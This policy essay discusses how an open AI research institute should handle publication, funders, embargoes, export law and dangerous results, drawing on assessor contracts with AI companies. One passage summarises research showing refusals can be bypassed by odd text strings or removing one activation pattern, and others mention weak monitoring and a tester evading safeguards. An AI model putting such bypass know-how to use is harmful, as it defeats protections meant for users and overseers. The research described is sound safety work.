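Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows how to write a narrower exception. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, warns developers about a security vulnerability before publishing it. To count as one, a flaw must be:

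- reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable
- likely to give malicious people real help in causing harm soon
- possible to fix with a specific technical change

Transluce puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Requiring that a fix be possible is especially useful, because there is no longer a reason to wait once the developer has made it.

An institute's managers could still call an embarrassing result a security problem, so somebody with no stake in the result should decide whether an exception applies. The exception should expire unless that person renews it.

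### What companies let outsiders publish

If an institute withholds a result, it can tell the public what kind of result is missing, which exception applies, who asked for the delay and when the delay ends. This prevents the institute from suppressing results silently, but readers still do not get them.

Recent contracts between AI companies and outside assessors show how well such notices work. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, as METR (2026) disclosed in a note at the top of its report. A few months later, METR has much more freedom and is one of the non-profits that examine OpenAI's models on the company's premises.

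In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company assessed the danger from its own models. METR's reviewers read the internal version, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing.

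The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A second assessment, in November, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

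METR could also correct the impression given by the public version of Anthropic's August report, which put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Privately, Anthropic thought a factor of more than two was plausible. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

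Readers learned METR's conclusions and knew that evidence was missing, but they could not check the reasoning. Publishing this way may be acceptable for a risk assessment, but it would be much less useful for a training recipe, because nobody can repeat an experiment from its conclusion alone.

Anthropic is open about having commercial reasons for secrecy. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, from mid-October 2026, explains that some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The post also announced that Anthropic had started giving six METR researchers access similar to that of its own staff. Under the new terms, quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only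 in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may publicly criticise those redactions. One category is information about the design of Anthropic's models, which is what an open institute would exist to publish.

OpenAI's November 2026 terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers almost everything that outsiders learn inside a company. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

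In return, Transluce may disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version, so at least one body outside the company's management can see the parts withheld from the public.

Apollo Research, another of the assessors, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI, or independent evidence, before it can publish what employees have told it. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these rights to explain Apollo's own limits "meta-transparency".

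The terms also cover conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve Transluce's staff. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which limit when a person may change jobs. Cooling-off periods do little good if a company can buy the whole organisation. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

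Critics consider the access too limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

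Others doubt that these assessors are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, that some of its own staff have close friends at those companies, and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR's later reviews were critical enough to weaken the charge that it would try to please Anthropic, but they did not remove its dependence on Anthropic for access. An open institute could avoid that dependence by studying its own models.

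### Money, boards and assets

A funder can delay results without a contractual right to do so if the institute can't afford to lose its support. Capping each funder's share of income, perhaps at 25%, reduces that dependence. Many existing projects would exceed such a cap. Nvidia, for example, provides just over half of the support for Ai2's OMAI project.

The limit on company funding must cover donated chips as well as money, and it should apply to each large programme separately. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, would let industry fund particular programmes at its proposed European laboratory, so a company could supply 5% of the laboratory's income and still pay for all of one programme.

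A funder may also try to give orders through the board. An institute can prevent this by letting someone else choose the board. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, lets its individual members do so. But a formally independent board may still lose control in a crisis. OpenAI's investors had no seats on its board when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and new members replaced most of the board.

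Irrevocable licences protect what an institute has already released, but they cannot make it publish new results. If it releases code, data and weights under such a licence, a later board or new owner cannot withdraw permission to use them. The institute must own the necessary rights when it grants the licence, and other organisations should keep copies in case it takes its own offline.

An asset lock stops people from turning an institute's property into private wealth. British law already provides one for community interest companies, which must keep their assets for the community's benefit. American charities face similar restrictions, which had some effect at OpenAI, where the foundation came out of the restructuring with a very valuable stake. But the restrictions preserved the foundation's wealth without keeping OpenAI's research open. An open institute's lock should also require anyone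 who takes over its models, data or unpublished results to accept the duty to publish.

An institute cannot stop employees from taking what they know with them when they leave. Ten former Ai2 employees took much of the know-how behind Olmo to Microsoft without taking any of Ai2's property. Researchers might also delay or soften a result to please a company they hope to join. To reduce that risk, the institute could set a cooling-off period that bars people who decide on publication from working for an affected company for six months after they leave.

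A rule against leaving to join an AI company makes recruitment harder, and California, where many AI companies are based, voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. An institute there could instead require staff to disclose when they are discussing a job with a company and to withdraw from any decision that affects that company. It could also require them to put their results and notes in its archive before they leave.

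### An invented case: the chip maker's request

Suppose an institute uses 1,000 chips, half of them on loan from a chip maker (the details are invented). At $2 per chip-hour, the loan is worth about $8.8 million a year. On 1 March the institute finishes testing a training method that works equally well on a rival's cheaper chips. The chip maker asks the institute to delay publication six months for a "security review" and hints that it may need its chips back.

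With no safeguards, the director could quietly agree and publish on 1 September. If 40 outside groups would each save $40,000 a month by using the method, the delay would cost them $9.6 million in total, none of which the institute would pay. The director might think the delay served the public, because the borrowed chips also produce other open research. But the chip maker would learn that its threat had worked, and could use it again.

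| Safeguard | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | The director can agree to drop the method altogether | The institute must publish, but can still wait six months |
| 60-day maximum embargo | The method comes out in September, or later if the chip maker asks again | The method comes out by 30 April, and the outside groups lose at most $3.2 million |
| Closed list of exceptions | A vague "security review" is enough | The chip maker must show a listed danger, and competition from cheaper chips is not one |
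| Public notice | Nobody outside knows about the request | Researchers and other funders know who asked for a delay, and can object |
| 25% limit on one funder | Losing the loan halves the institute's computing | Losing the loan costs no more than a quarter |
| Board that funders cannot appoint | The chip maker's representatives can vote for the delay or help dismiss the director | The chip maker can ask and threaten, but has no vote |
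| Irrevocable licence | The institute could withdraw the method later under pressure | Anyone who has the method can keep using it |

An asset lock would make no difference here, since nobody is trying to take over the institute. A cooling-off rule would matter only if the chip maker offered a job to someone involved in the decision.

The 60-day limit helps most because it also strengthens the director's position in negotiations. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can sometimes bargain better when they are unable to give in. A director who cannot grant a six-month delay can truthfully say so, which leaves the chip maker less to gain from a threat. The exceptions to the limit also have to be narrow, or the chip maker will argue that one applies.

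The chip maker might still take its chips back, whether in anger or because it has other uses for them. The 25% limit would reduce that loss, but with 500 chips from other sources, the institute could accept only 166 from the chip maker. It would then have a third less computing than with the larger loan, even in years when nobody threatened it. A young institute with few supporters might reasonably take the larger loan and rely on a contract that requires the chip maker to give a year's notice before ending the loan.

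The chip maker could also influence what the institute studies instead of asking for delays. It might renew the loan only for research that suits its chips. The institute would then publish every result on time, but outsiders would never know which experiments it had decided not to run. A multi-year loan that the institute can use for any project would protect against this better than any rule about publication.

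## Which results should an open institute hold back?

An institute that must publish within 60 days needs a short list of results it may withhold for longer. A method that makes models better at hacking is an obvious candidate. Some researchers would also withhold ordinary improvements in training, because these make every model more capable, including dangerous ones.

### The case against publishing everything

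An institute can release a withheld method later, but it cannot take back a published one. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* makes the same point about model weights. It was published by Thinking Machines, an American company that released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026.

The company's main example of possible harm is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Defenders could use such a model to fix flaws first, but attackers could use it to break into the many computers whose owners have not yet installed the fixes.

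A recipe is harder to misuse than a finished model, because a criminal who can download weights for free may not be able to pay for a training run. The cost of training protects the public much less when the recipe is for post-training. Adapting a large Llama model for Southeast Asia cost only about $150,000 in computing, which a criminal gang could afford.

Publication also helps every country. For now, American researchers gain a good deal from this, since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. But the best closed models are American, and officials in Washington would not welcome a paper that helped Chinese companies catch up. The Trump administration answered calls for a slowdown by saying that America can't pause because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone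 to slow the AI race* (2026). A government that thinks this way will probably hurry more as its rival gets closer.

Worries like these led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, to decide in 2018 to stop releasing all its findings, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). It feared that open publication could speed up the arrival of an uncontrollable superintelligent machine. The group had no product to protect, so its decision is better evidence of a sincere safety worry than OpenAI's silence about how it trained GPT-4.

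### Openness about what?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early analysis of these trade-offs in 2017. By "openness" Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, usually means promptly releasing code, algorithms and scientific ideas. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the short term, sharing lets more people use existing techniques at little cost, which is good on balance.
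2. Over a longer period, a laboratory that chooses to share probably speeds up progress. A rule forcing everyone to share might slow it down, because companies would expect to earn less from their discoveries.
3. In the long term, two problems matter most: whether people can control very advanced AI, and whether those who control it use it for the common good.
4. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so the race between them gets closer.
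5. Suppose the leader needs another six months to make its system safe. In a close race it would lose its lead by waiting, and with enough competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without the safeguards.
6. Openness also lets outsiders look for dangers. This may help safety more than performance, because developers can fool themselves more easily about how safe a system is than about how well it works.

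Bostrom thinks the effect in step 5 is an important argument against openness and the effect in step 6 is an important argument for it, so the answer depends on what a developer discloses.

| What the developer discloses | Bostrom's view | What an institute might publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risks | Good, if little else leaks out with them | A test for deception |
| Capabilities: what its systems can do, and may do soon | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race | A measurement of how well a model can hack |
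| Science and source code | Good in the near term, risky close to very advanced AI | A training recipe |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Its board's rules and decisions |

Bostrom uses "openness about capabilities" to mean telling people what a system can do. Explaining how to build the system belongs in the third row. An institute can therefore warn the public that a training method makes models much better at hacking without revealing the method.

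Step 5 is a weaker argument against an institute that trails the leading companies by a year, because the companies' closest rivals probably know most of what it would publish. It is a stronger argument against a laboratory that would try to keep up with those companies, like the proposed European one.

Bostrom also thought that openness might do little harm while very advanced AI was still far off, because the information would spread anyway before the critical stage. A laboratory could start open and close later. This is less reassuring now because leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research, according to a July 2026 letter from 1,224 of their employees, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Bostrom also points out that a plan to close later makes a promise to share the benefits of AI much less believable.

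### The case for publishing

Outsiders can check an institute's work only if they can see it, as Ai2's *Who Gets to Understand AI?* argues. Goodfire's study supports this, since it found a safety fault that Ai2 had missed.

Researchers have also learned from open models how fragile safety training is. Thinking Machines lists three discoveries that depended on direct access to weights: odd strings of text can get past a model's refusals, removing a single pattern of internal activity can switch the refusals off, and the refusals depend mostly on the first few words of an answer. These discoveries support releasing weights more than they support releasing recipes, although Goodfire's study needed both.

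Students need open research too. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* calls open science the foundation for developing talent. But students can learn a great deal from two-year-old methods, so their education is a weak reason to publish a dangerous new method quickly.

Whether open recipes would spread power is harder to settle. Konwinski (2026) warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few companies now hold the best models, the largest clusters and many of the best researchers, while universities can hardly get access to systems built on their own discoveries. Open recipes would spread the knowledge but not the clusters. Bostrom suggests that sharing algorithms makes computing power matter more, which favours governments and companies that are already rich. Still, open recipes would probably spread power somewhat, because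 a government or company that has chips but lacks know-how would become a more serious competitor.

### How much does a release add?

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond the harm people could already do without it. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, releasing another may add little risk.

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and released a small version of the model but withheld the full one. It did so because it feared malicious use and thought the industry needed to try out more responsible ways of publishing, according to *Should All AI Research Be Published?* (Harris, 2021). It then released larger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.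 OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or delaying its release may have given people time to prepare. We learn more from the fact that two people repeated the work within six months using OpenAI's description of its method. An institute that publishes a method that is cheap to repeat and withholds only the weights will not gain much time.

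Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They first identify a specific threat, how serious it is without open models, and what defences already exist. They then ask how much risk open models add, how easily people could defend against the added risk, and how uncertain the answer is. They found little evidence at the time that open models made hacking much worse, but stronger evidence that open image models had made it easier to produce fake sexual images of real people.

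Their conclusion about hacking is now out of date. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap held, people could download a model comparable to April's Claude Mythos Preview by about November.

Thinking Machines used a marginal-risk test before it released Inkling. Its staff and four outside organisations tested the model for dangerous abilities. The company also trained versions to comply with harmful requests, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing. Those versions did no better on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tasks than other open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

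This is a sensible test for a model that is behind the frontier, but small increases in risk can add up when many developers use it. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, each 5% more useful to criminals than the best one already available. Each developer can say that its own release adds little, but the last model is 63% more useful to criminals than the best one available before the first release.

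Recipes are also harder to test than models. Thinking Machines could measure what Inkling did after someone removed its safeguards, but an institute that tests a method on a small model can't be sure what a company with 50 times as many chips would achieve with it. The institute would have to test the method on models of several sizes and estimate its effect on larger ones.

### An objection to doing the research at all

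Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raises a more basic objection in an article by Celina Zhao for *Science*, which the blog Roughly Daily reproduced. Pierson argues that AI research may bring dangerous models closer whether or not anyone publishes it. She would welcome a race towards AI that cures cancer, "but that's not what we're racing toward".

If Pierson is right, a rule about publication comes too late. By the time an institute decides to withhold a method, its researchers already know how it works, and some of them may leave for a company, as ten of Ai2's staff did. The institute would instead have to avoid researching some subjects.

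I think the objection matters less for a small institute than for a large one.

A programme the size of Olmo would cost roughly 1/500 of what Anthropic seems to spend on computing for development. It would rarely speed up the leading companies, although a single good idea could. An institute can also favour subjects that Pierson would presumably find less worrying, such as data quality, testing and the causes of unwanted behaviour.

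### What American law allows

In the United States, export rules are the main legal limit on what an institute may share. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad, or to share it with a foreign national inside the country. But the rules exempt unclassified technology and software that the public can get and pass on without restriction. Posting it on a public website is enough to qualify under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. The exemption leaves out some encryption software and files for making guns, but it does cover AI recipes.

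Research is also exempt before publication if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. Under BIS rules, a result can lose this exemption once an institution decides to keep it restricted, and sharing it may then require a licence. *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption*, guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, says the exemption applies only if scientists have neither given sponsors power over publication nor accepted limits on their colleagues' citizenship.

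These rules would let an institute post a hacking method online for everyone. Rather perversely, if it gave the method only to 100 vetted researchers, it might need licences for the foreign ones.

UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* quotes a long-standing policy that the government should classify the results of federally funded basic research if it needs to control them, and otherwise leave them unrestricted. This policy should keep most work on a federally funded project like Ai2's OMAI free of government restrictions.

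The government has already used export rules against AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government's account was that a tester had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that made it a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

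The Commerce Department later eased the block, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The block's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that people who use a model online receive its answers but not its weights or code, so nobody has exported the model to them.

An institute that had already published its recipe would be in a much safer position than Anthropic, because the exemption would cover the recipe and the institute would have no service to switch off. A cautious director could still delay publication after receiving a government letter. BIS could also try to narrow the exemption, but it might then face a free-speech challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment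 Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, so a written recipe probably has stronger protection than a finished model.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Washington began to discuss limits on open weights. Nvidia organised a letter opposing such limits. Masnick (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever supporting a ban but called for mandatory safety tests before the release of any model, open or closed. In November Meyers (2026) was still asking, in *Where the Weight Lies*, whether anyone could put a ban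 into practice.

A ban on open weights would leave an institute free to publish papers and perhaps code, but other researchers would lose the checkpoints they need to study training. Mandatory tests would do less damage, but they would add cost and delay, especially for an institute that releases a checkpoint from every stage of training.

Another dispute concerns distillation. In a September 2026 advisory, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It would pose little threat to an institute's own models, since anyone could download them. The institute's training data is a bigger problem, because a recipe that uses a closed model's answers may break that model's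 terms, and other researchers may be unable to repeat it legally.

Using open models instead is safer but may not remove every doubt. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). An institute should therefore record which model generated each part of its data.

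An institute that shares its machines may also have to restrict who uses them. Since 19 November 2026, data centres with advanced chips may need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such a company could read the institute's recipe freely but might not be able to run it on the institute's chips.

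### Four ways to decide

| Procedure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish by default | Fast, cheap and hard for funders to influence | Attackers get a dangerous method as soon as defenders do |
| Delay every result for a fixed time | Gives staff time to notice a danger | Holds up harmless work, and does little unless someone uses the time to prepare |
| Release to vetted researchers | Defenders can start early | Somebody must choose them, and any of them may leak the method |
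| Ask an independent panel | Can weigh each case | Slow, and its members may be too cautious |

These procedures can be combined. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of release for open-weight models, chosen according to how safe a model has been shown to be. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can Open-Weight Models Ever Be Safe?* recommends stricter conditions for more capable models and suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users. Thinking Machines would start with monitored access, then let users adapt a model on the company's own machines, and release the weights only if the evidence supported it. The company has a commercial interest in the second stage because it sells that kind of service. It hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, and without such a standard a developer could stay at an early stage indefinitely.

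A private safety panel that can block publication also raises a legal problem, because results might lose the research exemption from export rules until the panel clears them. The rules name a few kinds of review that leave the exemption intact, such as checks for patent problems or for a sponsor's confidential information, but review by a private safety panel isn't one of them. Voluntary review by the US government can also be compatible with the exemption. The legal risk is a good reason to send the panel only results that seem to fit a listed danger, and to publish the rest by default.

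### Three results

Suppose an institute finishes three projects. The first is a better way to remove duplicate and low-quality pages from training data. The second is a way to train equally good models with less computing power. The third is a set of practice tasks and rewards that makes an ordinary open-weight model far better at breaking into computer networks.

| | Data cleaning | Efficient training | Hacking method |
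|---|---|---|---|
| Publish by default | Everyone benefits at once | Small laboratories benefit, but so does everyone in the race | Criminals can use it immediately |
| Fixed delay | Costs time for no gain in safety | Gives time to measure the effect | Helps only if defenders get it first |
| Vetted researchers | Excludes most people who could use it | Gives the chosen laboratories an advantage | Gives defenders a head start |
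| Independent panel | Unnecessary | Useful for a very large saving | Necessary |

The institute should publish the data-cleaning method straight away, but it would need to take more care if the method also removed dangerous material. Thinking Machines cites early evidence that filtering out documents about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons weakens a model's dangerous abilities without harming its other abilities. The institute could publish such a filter, but it shouldn't publish the documents the filter removed, because they would give anyone planning an attack a ready-made collection.

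Whether to hold back the efficient training method depends largely on how much it saves. Suppose the cost of reproducing a given model already falls by two-thirds each year. A method that cuts the cost by 10% would bring that fall forward by about five weeks, while one that cuts it tenfold would bring it forward by about two years. The institute could publish the 10% method by default and send the tenfold one to the panel.

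Even for the tenfold saving, the panel should probably allow only a short extra delay, while safety researchers test what models trained this way can do. A long delay would mainly protect companies that had found the method themselves, and the institute exists partly to end that advantage. Companies have published ways to make large savings before. Talisman's *When the Commons Disappears* describes a 2024 paper in which DeepSeek explained how to cut by 93.3% the memory its model uses to keep track of earlier text.

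The hacking method is the clearest case for withholding. Transluce's exception for security flaws would not cover it, because no single patch can stop a general method of finding flaws. The institute would need a separate exception for methods that make models substantially better at attacking computers than anything people can already download.

Vetted defenders could use the trained model on the institute's machines without receiving its weights or the method, and the institute could cut off anyone who misused it. Anthropic did something similar when it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The institute could also publish any defences it had found and how much the method improves hacking. Competitors would still learn that such a method exists, but network owners would know what to prepare for.

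The panel should review the hacking method every three months. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, a method that is dangerous in January may add little by August, and the institute should then publish it.
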